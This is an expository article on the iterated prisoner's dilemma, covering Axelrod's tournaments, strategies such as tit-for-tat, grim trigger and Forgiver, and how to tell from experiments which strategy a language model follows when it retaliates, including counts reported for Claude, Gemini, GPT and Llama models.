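# Do language models play tit-for-tat? Retaliation and the use of history in repeated games

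## The repeated prisoner's dilemma, Axelrod's tournaments and how a language model plays

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players play many rounds, and in each round they choose simultaneously, without conferring, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). In any single round a player earns more by defecting, but two players who both cooperate earn more than two who both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the one-round version at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The name comes from a story about two prisoners who must each decide whether to inform on the other. Biologists, economists and political scientists have since used the repeated game to study how cooperation can arise when no one enforces promises.

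The most famous rule for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. It won two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, organised around 1980. Researchers now have large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the same game. They list the opponent's past moves in the model's prompt, and when those moves include a defection, the model often defects next. It is hard to tell whether the model is playing tit-for-tat, because several other rules also respond to a defection by defecting, including one that then defects in every later round.

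### One round and many

The usual payoffs are those Axelrod used in his tournaments (*The Evolution of Cooperation*, 1984). Each outcome has a two-letter label with the player's own move first, so CD means the player cooperated and the opponent defected.

| Outcome | Player's points | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 3 | 3 |
| CD | 0 | 5 |
| DC | 5 | 0 |
| DD | 1 | 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. Defecting is therefore better whatever the opponent does. The opponent faces the same payoffs, so both players defect and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Any payoffs ranked DC, CC, DD, CD from best to worst, with the player's own move written first, create the same dilemma. The definition also requires CC to be worth more than the average of DC and CD,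 so that players cannot escape the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other. Here that average is 2.5, which is less than the 3 points for CC.

In a repeated game, a defection now can lose a player points later. Axelrod writes w for the weight of the next round relative to the present one. It is lower if players care less about later points or if the game is more likely to stop. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates scores 3 + 3w + 3w² + ..., or 3/(1 − w). A player who always defects scores 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Always cooperating scores at least as much as always defecting when w is 1/2 or more. At w = 0.9, cooperating scores 30 and defecting scores 14.

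Another deviation is to alternate defection and cooperation. Against tit-for-tat this yields 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − w²), which beats steady cooperation when w is below 2/3. Axelrod proved that no other deviation needs checking, because tit-for-tat's choice depends only on the other player's last move. So with these payoffs and w of at least 2/3, a player facing tit-for-tat can't do better than always cooperating.

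This result is weaker than it may sound. Whatever w is, the best reply to an opponent who always defects is to defect too, so in a population of defectors no individual can gain by changing strategy. Axelrod's first proposition is that when the future matters enough, no rule is best against every opponent. The future may not matter enough, however. In one of the tournaments for language models in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), a match had a 75% chance of ending after each round, which makes w 0.25. At that value, defection is the better reply even to tit-for-tat.

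In theory, two rational players who both know which round is last will never cooperate. Suppose they know that the game lasts exactly 200 rounds. In round 200, both defect because there are no later rounds to consider. In round 199, both can foresee this and know that nothing they do will change it, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to round 198 and to every round before it. Game theorists call this backward induction. It predicts that each player ends up with 200 points, when each could have earned 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

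Each step of the backward induction assumes that the opponent will reason the same way in every later round, and people often don't. When the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams played a hundred rounds for Flood and Dresher, both frequently cooperated. Still, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) points out that defection can be the optimal choice even in the repeated game when a player knows the number of rounds. If an experimenter tells a model that ten rounds remain and the model defects, it may be responding to the known end of the game rather than retaliating for an earlier defection. If the length is unknown or open-ended, the induction can't start because there is no known last round.

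### Axelrod's two tournaments

In 1979 Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. He received fourteen, from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists, and added a fifteenth, RANDOM, which cooperated or defected at random with equal probability. Every program played every other program and a copy of itself in games of 200 rounds, and Axelrod ran the whole tournament five times to get more stable averages. He ranked the programs by their average points per game, regardless of whether they outscored their opponents in individual games.

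The shortest program, tit-for-tat, won. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto had submitted it. It averaged 504 points, where two players would get 600 each if they always cooperated and 200 each if they never did.

Axelrod found that the top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they were never the first to defect, except possibly in the last couple of rounds, and that none of the others were. The nice programs averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs scored about 600 points against each other, and there were enough of them to raise each other's averages.

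The ranking among the eight depended largely on how they scored against two unsuccessful entries that Axelrod called kingmakers. The more important was DOWNING, which estimated how likely its opponent was to cooperate after DOWNING cooperated and after it defected, then chose the moves that would earn it the most points in the long run. It began by assuming that its opponent would not respond to its moves, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit-for-tat retaliated immediately and returned to cooperation as soon as DOWNING did, which changed DOWNING's estimates enough that it expected to score more by cooperating. In the full score table, reprinted in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015), tit-for-tat scored 597 points against DOWNING, while FRIEDMAN, a nice program that never cooperated again after a single defection by its opponent, scored 207.

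The same tournament exposed a weakness in tit-for-tat. Another entry, JOSS, played the same strategy except that it defected 10% of the time after its opponent cooperated. In one game that Axelrod prints, JOSS defected unprovoked in round 6. Tit-for-tat retaliated in round 7, JOSS retaliated in round 8, and the two went on defecting on alternate moves. JOSS defected unprovoked again in round 25, and from then on both defected in every round. Those two unprovoked defections left both players with poor scores, 241 for JOSS and 236 for tit-for-tat.

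Axelrod concluded that the entrants had been too competitive and too slow to forgive. He found that tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after the other player defects twice in a row, would have won if anyone had entered it. He then sent this analysis to everyone who wanted to enter a second tournament.

Sixty-two entries came from six countries. Many were from computer hobbyists who had seen announcements in magazines, and one of these hobbyists was ten years old. Adding RANDOM brought the field to 63. This time the players did not know how long a game would last. Axelrod drew five game lengths in advance from a distribution with a 0.00346 chance of stopping at each move, and used the same five for every pair.

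Rapoport alone submitted tit-for-tat, and it won again. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit-for-two-tats, which came twenty-fourth. The lesson of the first tournament had been to forgive more, and enough entrants had prepared for opponents who had learned it. A program named TESTER, for example, defected in the first round to test whether the opponent would retaliate. If the opponent ever did, TESTER cooperated as an apology and played tit-for-tat from then on. Otherwise, it cooperated twice and then defected every other round. TESTER never defected twice in a row, so tit-for-two-tats never retaliated and was exploited for the whole game.

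Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four properties. It is nice, meaning it never defects first. It is provocable, or retaliatory, because it defects immediately after an uncalled-for defection, however well the game has gone so far. It is forgiving, because it punishes one defection once and cooperates again as soon as the opponent does, though it never returns to cooperation against an opponent who keeps defecting. It is also clear, because opponents can quickly work out the rule and see that exploiting it won't benefit them. Provocability surprised Axelrod. In a short article also called *The Evolution of Cooperation*, he recalled that he began the project believing one should be slow to anger, and learned from the results that one should respond early. Researchers have since used these traits to describe language models; *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), for instance, applied them to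 the play of Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5.

### What later work qualified

Tit-for-tat cannot win a match. It scores 5 points in a round only by punishing an opponent who has gone back to cooperating, and every such round follows an earlier one in which the opponent scored 5 against it. At best it draws, and at worst it loses by 5 points, the margin from a single betrayal, as it did against JOSS. Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol Rapoport, who submitted tit-for-tat) and colleagues reranked the first tournament by matches won, and tit-for-tat came last of fifteen with none.

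Both players can do well in this game, so counting wins is a strange way to measure success, and this ranking reflects how the rule works more than it refutes Axelrod.

In their second test, Rapoport and colleagues split the fifteen programs into three groups of five, sent each group's winner to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible groupings. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments, while the program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, second in the original ranking, won 30%. One reason to discount this gap is that much of what the format rewarded was a late defection against a known last round, which Axelrod's second tournament had ruled out. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program beat tit-for-tat by 600 to 595, the result of 198 rounds of mutual cooperation, one betrayal and one round of mutual defection. Finals were mostly between nice programs that otherwise tied at 600,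 and in one example the paper works through, a single point separated the top three.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code of all 63 programs running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the replays. Otto Borufsen's program, which came third in 1980, won about 31%, so it could have won the original tournament with different random draws.

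The field was also friendly, with programs cooperating in 75% of moves on average, partly because many entrants had designed theirs with tit-for-tat in mind. When Knight and colleagues added one strategy from a modern library of 209, tit-for-tat still won in about 85% of cases. It won in about 61% when they added three and about 75% when they added four. When they ran all 272 strategies together, machine-trained programs took most of the top places. Borufsen's program ranked sixteenth, the highest of the 1980 entries, and tit-for-tat finished below it.

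Errors do more damage. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they alternate between CD and DC, averaging 2.5 points each. A second accident can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Over a long enough game, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four outcomes, however rare the accidents, and each player averages 2.25 points. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1% chance of flipping, cooperation across the 1980 field fell from 75% to 65%. Tit-for-tat dropped behind Borufsen's program, which now ranked tenth and had a built-in way to escape alternating defections. They add that the test is a little unfair, since entrants warned of errors would have written different programs.

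### Five strategies in one table

Tit-for-tat is a memory-one strategy, meaning that each move after the first depends only on the previous round. Such a strategy consists of an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result of that round (CC, CD, DC or DD).

| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
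| Generous tit-for-tat (10% version) | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses a forgiveness rate of 10%, and other studies choose other rates. At 10%, two such players who fall into alternating retaliation after an accidental defection get out of it after ten rounds on average.

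Grim trigger is FRIEDMAN's rule, which is to cooperate until the opponent's first defection and then defect for the rest of the game. A player can follow it by remembering only the previous round, because once it has started defecting, its own last move is always D, and the rule defects after both DC and DD. The row in the table matches the full rule only while the player makes no mistakes of its own. If the player defects by accident, the row keeps defecting without any provocation. If the player cooperates by accident during its punishment and the opponent cooperates in the same round, the row goes back to cooperating, but the full rule would keep defecting.

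Win-stay, lose-shift repeats a move that scored 3 or 5 points and changes one that scored 0 or 1. Two such players recover quickly from an accidental defection, because both defect in the next round, score only 1 point each, and then go back to cooperating. But after DC the rule defects again, so it keeps exploiting an opponent who doesn't retaliate. Forgiver defects only if it cooperated and its opponent defected in the previous round. It can escape mutual defection, where tit-for-tat stays stuck, but after one accident two Forgivers take turns retaliating forever, as two tit-for-tat players do.

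All five rules cooperate after both players cooperate (CC). After the player cooperates and the opponent defects (CD), four of the rules always defect and the fifth nearly always does, so a player who defects at that point could be following any of them. We can tell the rules apart only by what the player does after its own defections.

### How a language model takes its turn

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines a strategy as a function from the history of both players' moves to a probability of choosing each action. A language model fits this definition, but it receives the history and gives its move as text. Before each round, the experimenter's software writes a prompt containing the rules, the payoffs and some record of past moves. The software then extracts a move from the model's reply, looks up or computes the opponent's move, and adds the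 round to the record.

The opponent may be another model, a person or a scripted opponent, which is a fixed program such as tit-for-tat or always-defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* used thirteen scripted strategies so that every model would face the same opponents. A model's output usually involves some randomness, so the same prompt can produce cooperation on one call and defection on the next. Researchers therefore repeat the call and count the results to estimate the probabilities in the table above.

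A language model in these experiments keeps no record of the game between calls, so it can use an earlier round only if the prompt includes that round or something else in the text reveals what happened in it. Each of Axelrod's programs received the opponent's last move, its own last move, the round number, both scores and a random number. Rapoport's tit-for-tat returned the opponent's last move, but programs that needed a longer memory stored it in their own variables. Danny Champion's entry, for example, kept a running count of the opponent's cooperative moves, and Knight and colleagues had to fix a bug that could carry the count over from one match into the next.

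The prompt for the fourth round of a game could look like the one below. It calls cooperation J and defection F, as *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* does, so that the labels don't suggest which choice is the decent one.

> You are playing a game with another player over many rounds. In each round you both choose J or F at the same time.
>
> If you both choose J, you each get 3 points. If you both choose F, you each get 1 point. If one of you chooses F and the other J, the one who chose F gets 5 points and the other gets 0.
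>
> Round 1: you chose J, the other player chose J.
>
> Round 2: you chose J, the other player chose F.
>
> Round 3: you chose F, the other player chose J.
>
> It is now round 4. Reply with one letter, J or F.

In the labels used above, the record is CC, CD, DC. The opponent defected in the second round, and the player retaliated in the third, when the opponent had returned to cooperation. Tit-for-tat, its generous version and Forgiver play J next. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift play F.

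Deleting the lines for rounds 1 and 2 doesn't change the answer any of the five rules gives, because the last round is still DC. But the remaining line no longer shows what the player was retaliating against, only that the player defected against a cooperator for no visible reason. A language model receives the whole text, so it may well answer the shorter prompt differently.

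## How to tell tit-for-tat from other kinds of retaliation

Tit-for-tat uses only the opponent's last move. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, call strategies like this reactive. Grim trigger, Forgiver and win-stay-lose-shift also use the player's own last move. So to show that a language model plays tit-for-tat, an experimenter has to look at how the model responds to a defection both when it has just cooperated and when it has just defected.

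### Two differences

Let P(C after CD) be the probability that a player cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its opponent defected, and likewise for the other three outcomes. Retaliation is P(C after CC) − P(C after CD) when the player itself cooperated in the last round, and P(C after DC) − P(C after DD) when it defected. Each subtraction keeps the player's own last move fixed, so only the opponent's move can account for the difference.

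| Strategy | P(C after CC) − P(C after CD) | P(C after DC) − P(C after DD) |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (10% version) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | −1 |

Tit-for-tat, grim trigger, Forgiver and win-stay/lose-shift all score 1 in the first column, meaning they retaliate equally after a betrayal, so retaliation alone is not evidence of tit-for-tat.

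Some studies measure only the first difference. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) had language models play 30-round games against opponents programmed to be either generous or extortionate, and reported P(C after CC) − P(C after CD) as the "conditional cooperation drop". The aim was to find models that keep cooperating with an opponent that exploits them, and a score near zero identifies those. But a model that scores 1 could be following any of the four rules.

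The second difference is more useful, but it can't distinguish grim trigger from Forgiver. After its own defection, grim trigger never cooperates and Forgiver always does, yet both score 0 because the opponent's last move doesn't affect what they do. A study therefore needs to report the four probabilities as well as the differences.

Two equal differences don't prove tit-for-tat either. Suppose a player always cooperates after CC, never after DD, and half the time after CD or DC. Both differences are 0.5, as they could be for a reactive player, but this player's own last move also matters, because it cooperates twice as often after CC as after DC. Its rule is semi-grim, which means the probability of cooperating is the same after CD and DC. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, cite work by the economist Yves Breitmoser in which semi-grim rules describe human play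 well, so this is a realistic alternative to tit-for-tat.

### Two probes

The four rules with no random element differ only in whether they cooperate or defect after DC and after DD. They cover all four possible combinations.

An experimenter can therefore identify the rule with two scripted opponents, one that leads to DC and one that leads to DD.

The first opponent defects only in round 2. All four players cooperate in rounds 1 and 2, then defect in round 3 because the opponent defected in round 2. In round 4, tit-for-tat cooperates because it copies the opponent's last move, and Forgiver cooperates because it does so after any defection of its own. Both then cooperate for the rest of the game. Grim trigger keeps defecting because it defects in every round after an opponent's first defection. Win-stay, lose-shift also keeps defecting, because defecting against a cooperating opponent scores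 5 points and it repeats a move that scores well.

The second opponent always defects. All four players cooperate in round 1 and defect in round 2. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger keep defecting. In round 3, Forgiver cooperates because it has just defected, and win-stay, lose-shift cooperates because mutual defection earned it only 1 point. Both defect in round 4 and continue to alternate between cooperation and defection.

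| Player | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent that defects once** | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat, Forgiver | C | C | D | C | C | C |
| Grim trigger, win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| **Opponent that always defects** | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat, grim trigger | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| Forgiver, win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | C | D | C | D |

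Each opponent splits the four rules into two pairs, and the pairs are different. It takes both to identify a single rule:

| | Keeps defecting against always-defect | Alternates against always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Defects once after a single defection** | Tit-for-tat | Forgiver |
| **Defects for good after a single defection** | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |

A player that only wanted points would also end up in the grim trigger cell if it had worked out that these opponents don't react to anything. The first opponent keeps cooperating even when the player defects, so defecting earns 5 points a round instead of 3. Against the second opponent, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. To tell this player from one with a lasting grudge, the experimenter needs an opponent that defects once and then plays tit-for-tat. If the game is likely to go on long enough, cooperating with that opponent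 earns more points, and only the player with a grudge would keep defecting.

Generous tit-for-tat takes more games to identify. Against an opponent that always defects, a version that forgives each defection with 10% probability has nine chances to forgive in a ten-round game. In about 39% of such games it never forgives, so its moves are identical to those of ordinary tit-for-tat.

### One accidental defection in self-play

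Researchers often have two copies of the same model play each other. The test is then how one copy responds when the other defects by accident, or when the experimenter changes one move to a defection. Suppose two copies of a strategy are cooperating and one defects by mistake in round 2. In each outcome below, the move of the player who made the mistake is listed first.

| Both players use | Round 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Long-run points per round |
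|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC | 2.5 |
| Forgiver | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC | 2.5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | DC | DD | CC | CC | CC | 3 |
| Grim trigger | DC | CD | DD | DD | DD | 1 |

Only the win-stay, lose-shift pair returns to mutual cooperation. In the grim trigger pair, the player who made the mistake has no reason to punish its partner until the partner retaliates in round 3. After that, neither cooperates again.

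If two copies of a model take turns defecting, they could be playing tit-for-tat or Forgiver. Testing the model against an opponent that always defects would show which. Lasting mutual defection is weaker evidence of grim trigger, because two tit-for-tat players can also reach it after a second accidental defection.

These results depend on the players moving simultaneously. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a version in which the players take turns and found the reverse. Two Forgivers return to cooperation within three rounds of a mistake, while two win-stay, lose-shift players can't recover without another mistake.

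### Testing for a longer memory

The differences and probes assume that the player uses only the last round, but a language model with the whole game in its prompt may well use more. To test this, an experimenter can give the model two records that end with the same round but differ in earlier rounds. If the model's probability of cooperating differs between them, its play is memory-sensitive. The experimenter can also keep the results the same and change only how many rounds the prompt includes or how it words them.

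The two records compared have to differ only in the opponent's moves. If one record is longer, the model might be responding to the stage of the game. If the player's own earlier moves differ, the model might be responding to its own past conduct. One suitable pair is CC followed by CC, and CD followed by CC. The player cooperated throughout both records, and the only difference is that the opponent defected two rounds ago in the second.

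In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) gave each model all sixteen possible two-round records, fifty times each. When both players had cooperated in the last round (CC), four of the models cooperated whatever had happened before it. Claude Sonnet 4 defected if its opponent had betrayed it in the earlier round (CD), so it does use more than the last round. This matters less in practice because Claude always defected immediately after a betrayal, so it would never reach CD followed by CC in its own games unless something changed one of its moves.

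A player can retaliate and also use more history than the last round. T2, a strategy that Anwar and Georgalos consider, answers a defection with exactly two rounds of punishment and then returns to cooperation. Against the opponent that defects only in round 2, it plays C, C, D, D, C, C. In both rounds 3 and 4, T2 defects and the opponent cooperates (DC), but T2 defects again after round 3 and cooperates after round 4, because by then it has finished punishing. A rule based only on the last round could not retaliate this way.

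T2 also shows the problem with sorting moves by the last round alone. Researchers would find that it cooperated after DC half the time and might conclude that it chose at random, even though its moves are never random. Against an opponent that always defects, it plays C, D, D, C, D, D, and its cooperation rate after DD would also approach 50%. The two differences would be 1 and 0, the same as for grim trigger and Forgiver, although T2 is a different strategy from both.

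Pal and colleagues make a similar point about *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, which counted how often models cooperated after each of the four outcomes. The prompts in that study included up to 20 past rounds, so the counts are averages over many different records and don't amount to a memory-one strategy, though they look like one. The averages fairly describe what the models did against those opponents, but using them to predict play against a new opponent would be risky, because that opponent would produce a different mix of records.

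### Estimating strategies from ordinary games

When a person plays a repeated game in an experiment, several strategies may fit the same series of choices. Economists faced this problem long before anyone ran such experiments with language models. Their usual solution is the strategy frequency estimation method, which Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced in 2011. It starts from a list of candidate strategies and estimates what share of the participants use each one.

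The method assumes that each participant follows one strategy from the list but occasionally plays the opposite move by mistake, with probability γ. If m of a participant's moves match a strategy and n don't, the probability of the whole sequence under that strategy is (1 − γ)^m × γ^n.

A player who makes the moves C, C, D, C, C, C against the opponent that defects once matches tit-for-tat in all six rounds. If γ is 0.1, the probability of these moves under tit-for-tat is 0.9^6, or about 0.53. A player who always cooperates would have to slip once, in round 3, to produce the same moves, so their probability is about 0.06. Grim trigger would require three slips, in rounds 4, 5 and 6, which lowers the probability to about 0.0007. Forgiver fits as well as tit-for-tat because both strategies make the same moves against this opponent.

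The researcher doesn't know which strategy each participant uses, so the method weights these probabilities by the strategies' shares in the population and adds them up to get the overall probability of each participant's moves. A computer then searches for the shares and the value of γ that make the combined data from all participants most probable.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested whether strategies can be inferred from round-by-round choices by having people specify their strategies directly. Statistical methods recovered the strategies fairly well. Most of the strategies people chose were one of three simple ones, always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and the mix varied systematically with the payoffs and the chance that the game would continue. So even among people, a player who retaliates may well be playing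 grim trigger rather than tit-for-tat. The three do not include Forgiver or win-stay, lose-shift, both of which come up often in the literature on language models.

Anwar and Georgalos applied the method both to people and to a language model. Their 234 participants played games that had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, some against GPT-5.2 and some against each other. The estimated shares, in per cent, were:

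| Strategy | People playing GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2 in those games | People playing people, chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40 | 0 | 5 |
| Always cooperate | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 90 | 40 |
| Grim trigger | 40 | 8 | 28 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| T2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The 90% for GPT-5.2 is about as strong a result for tit-for-tat as this method can give. It seems unlikely that the method counted a Forgiver as tit-for-tat here, though it could have in principle, since Forgiver was not on the list of candidates. Many of the people defected persistently, and a Forgiver would have kept cooperating in the middle of those runs of defection. The method would have had to treat that cooperation as slips, but the estimated slip rate for GPT-5.2 was only 3%.

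A long punishment is evidence of a grudge only if the opponent has stopped defecting, because a tit-for-tat player also defects to the end against someone who never goes back to cooperating. In the same games, once a person had defected, GPT-5.2 punished for 2.4 rounds on average, and in roughly 60% of cases it was still defecting when the game ended. Anwar and Georgalos connect this with the unforgiving play that earlier researchers found in GPT-4. I am hesitant to make that connection because 40% of these people always defected and another 40% played grim trigger, and neither strategy returns to cooperation after defecting.

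### Why peaceful games are uninformative

When GPT-5.2 and its partner could chat before the first round, the estimates changed to 47% tit-for-tat and 43% grim trigger. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the change to the games the model happened to play, most of which contained very little defection. They don't believe the chat gave the model a new strategy.

Until someone defects, tit-for-tat, grim trigger, Forgiver, win-stay-lose-shift, T2 and a player who always cooperates all cooperate. In the calculation above, six rounds of mutual cooperation have a probability of 0.53 under each. Moving half the population from tit-for-tat to grim trigger would leave the total unchanged, so the data can't favour either strategy. Only rounds after a defection help tell these strategies apart. They made up 46.5% of rounds when people played GPT-5.2 without chat, and 15.8% when they could chat before the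 first round.

A reader may still think they see a strategy in such games. In the experiment in *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, participants built simple models to fit records of play. They tended to infer a punishment strategy when several strategies fitted equally well.

Many games between language models can't show whether the models retaliate, because no model defects early enough for its opponent to respond. Pal and colleagues had five models play each other, and copies of themselves, in games that they described as lasting at least ten rounds. Every model cooperated in every round. When they described the games as lasting exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in every game, but only in the last round, when its opponent had no chance to respond. The other four models never defected.

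## What models choose when shown only the last one or two rounds

Friendly games provide little information, so Pal and colleagues made up the previous round. They told a model what it and its opponent had just done and asked for its next move. This gave them a response to every possible outcome, including those the model would seldom reach in its own games.

The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google DeepMind, GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. The prompt described an interaction with "another agent" over several rounds, in which each side chose L or R and tried to accumulate points. It never mentioned the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation or defection. The payoffs were Axelrod's 3, 0, 5 and 1, and L was the cooperative choice. The model had to answer with one letter and no explanation.

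### One round shown

Each model made five decisions 50 times each: the opening move, and the move after CC, CD, DC and DD. The table shows how many times it cooperated in each case. The last column gives the closest strategy according to Pal and colleagues, and the top row shows what tit-for-tat would do.

| Model | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
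| *Tit-for-tat* | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift, roughly |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat, roughly |

Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected every time after a betrayal. Their choices in the CC and CD columns fit tit-for-tat, but each model departed from it in the DC column, the DD column or both. Claude cooperated after mutual defection (DD), where tit-for-tat would defect. GPT-4o kept defecting after its opponent cooperated (DC), where tit-for-tat would cooperate. Gemini did the same in 49 of 50 trials, and GPT-5 departed from tit-for-tat in both columns.

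Of the five models, only Llama responded to the opponent as tit-for-tat does after rounds in which the model itself had defected. It cooperated 49 times if the opponent had cooperated and 28 times if the opponent had defected, a difference of 0.42 in probability. The same difference is 0 for Claude and GPT-4o, −0.40 for Gemini and −0.46 for GPT-5. Llama, the model closest to copying its opponent, is also the only one that sometimes cooperated after a betrayal (CD). Generous tit-for-tat would forgive equally often after CD and DD, but Llama forgave 13 times after CD and 28 times after DD, so it isn't a clean case of that strategy.

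The strategy names are less precise than the counts. After mutual defection (DD), Gemini defected in 29 of 50 trials and cooperated in the other 21, so by majority it is closer to grim trigger than to win-stay, lose-shift. For a later experiment, the paper's supplement reports the same 21 cooperative choices out of 50 after DD, but this time labels the strategy grim trigger.

Repeating a prompt 50 times is also less informative here than it would be with people. Pal and colleagues chose settings that make the models' answers nearly deterministic. For every model except GPT-5, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero. A count of 50 or 0 therefore mostly shows that a model gives the same answer to the same prompt, and it is weak evidence of how the model would answer a slightly different one.

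### Two rounds shown

The table below gives the full results of the experiment in which Pal and colleagues showed models two rounds. Each number is how often a model cooperated in 50 trials. A model that used only the last round would have similar numbers in the four rows that share a last round.

| Earlier round | Last round | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
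| CC | CC | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| CD | CC | 0 | 47 | 43 | 50 | 50 |
| DC | CC | 50 | 48 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| DD | CC | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| CC | CD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| CD | CD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DC | CD | 0 | 2 | 0 | 46 | 50 |
| DD | CD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 50 |
| CC | DC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 50 |
| CD | DC | 50 | 3 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| DC | DC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| DD | DC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 50 |
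| CC | DD | 50 | 29 | 4 | 48 | 50 |
| CD | DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 50 |
| DC | DD | 50 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 50 |
| DD | DD | 50 | 0 | 0 | 31 | 50 |

In the first four rows, Claude defected after CD followed by CC, while the other models cooperated at least 43 times whatever the earlier round was. Claude's other choices also depended on the earlier round. After DC, it cooperated only if the round before was CD, meaning that the opponent had betrayed Claude, Claude had retaliated, and the opponent had returned to cooperation. If Claude had defected without such a provocation, it kept defecting. After DD, it defected only if the round before was CD, meaning that the opponent had betrayed Claude and then defected again while Claude retaliated.

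Whether GPT-5 and Llama retaliated depended on the earlier round. GPT-5 never cooperated after CC followed by CD, where the opponent defected unprovoked. But it cooperated 46 times after DC followed by CD, where the opponent may have been retaliating for GPT-5's own defection. Tit-for-tat would defect in both cases. A player that doesn't retaliate when punished for its own defection can end the alternating retaliation that two tit-for-tat players fall into after a mistake.

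Llama cooperated 38 times after a first betrayal and never after two in a row, somewhat like tit-for-two-tats. One sentence in the paper's main text lists Llama among the models that always defected after CD, then describes it as willing to cooperate unless the opponent had exploited it twice in a row. The counts in the supplement support the second description. They also show that Gemini, which is not on the list, almost always defected after CD, so the paper may have listed Llama by mistake instead of Gemini.

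Pal and colleagues did not run the two probes described earlier. The moves below are what their counts imply for those probes if each model gives its more frequent answer in every round and never sees more than two past rounds.

| Player | Opponent defects only in round 2 | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| *Tit-for-tat* | C C D C C C | C D D D D D |
| Claude | C C D C C C | C D D C D D |
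| Gemini | C C D D D D | C D D D D D |
| GPT-4o | C C D D D D | C D D D D D |
| GPT-5 | C C D, then C or D equally often | C D D C D D |
| Llama | C C C C C C | C D C C D C |

Gemini and GPT-4o make the same moves as grim trigger in both games. Claude makes the same moves as tit-for-tat against the opponent that defects once, but against constant defection it tries cooperating again every third round. It would try every second round if shown only one past round. With the longer record, Claude therefore retaliates for longer against an opponent that keeps defecting, but forgives one that stops just as quickly.

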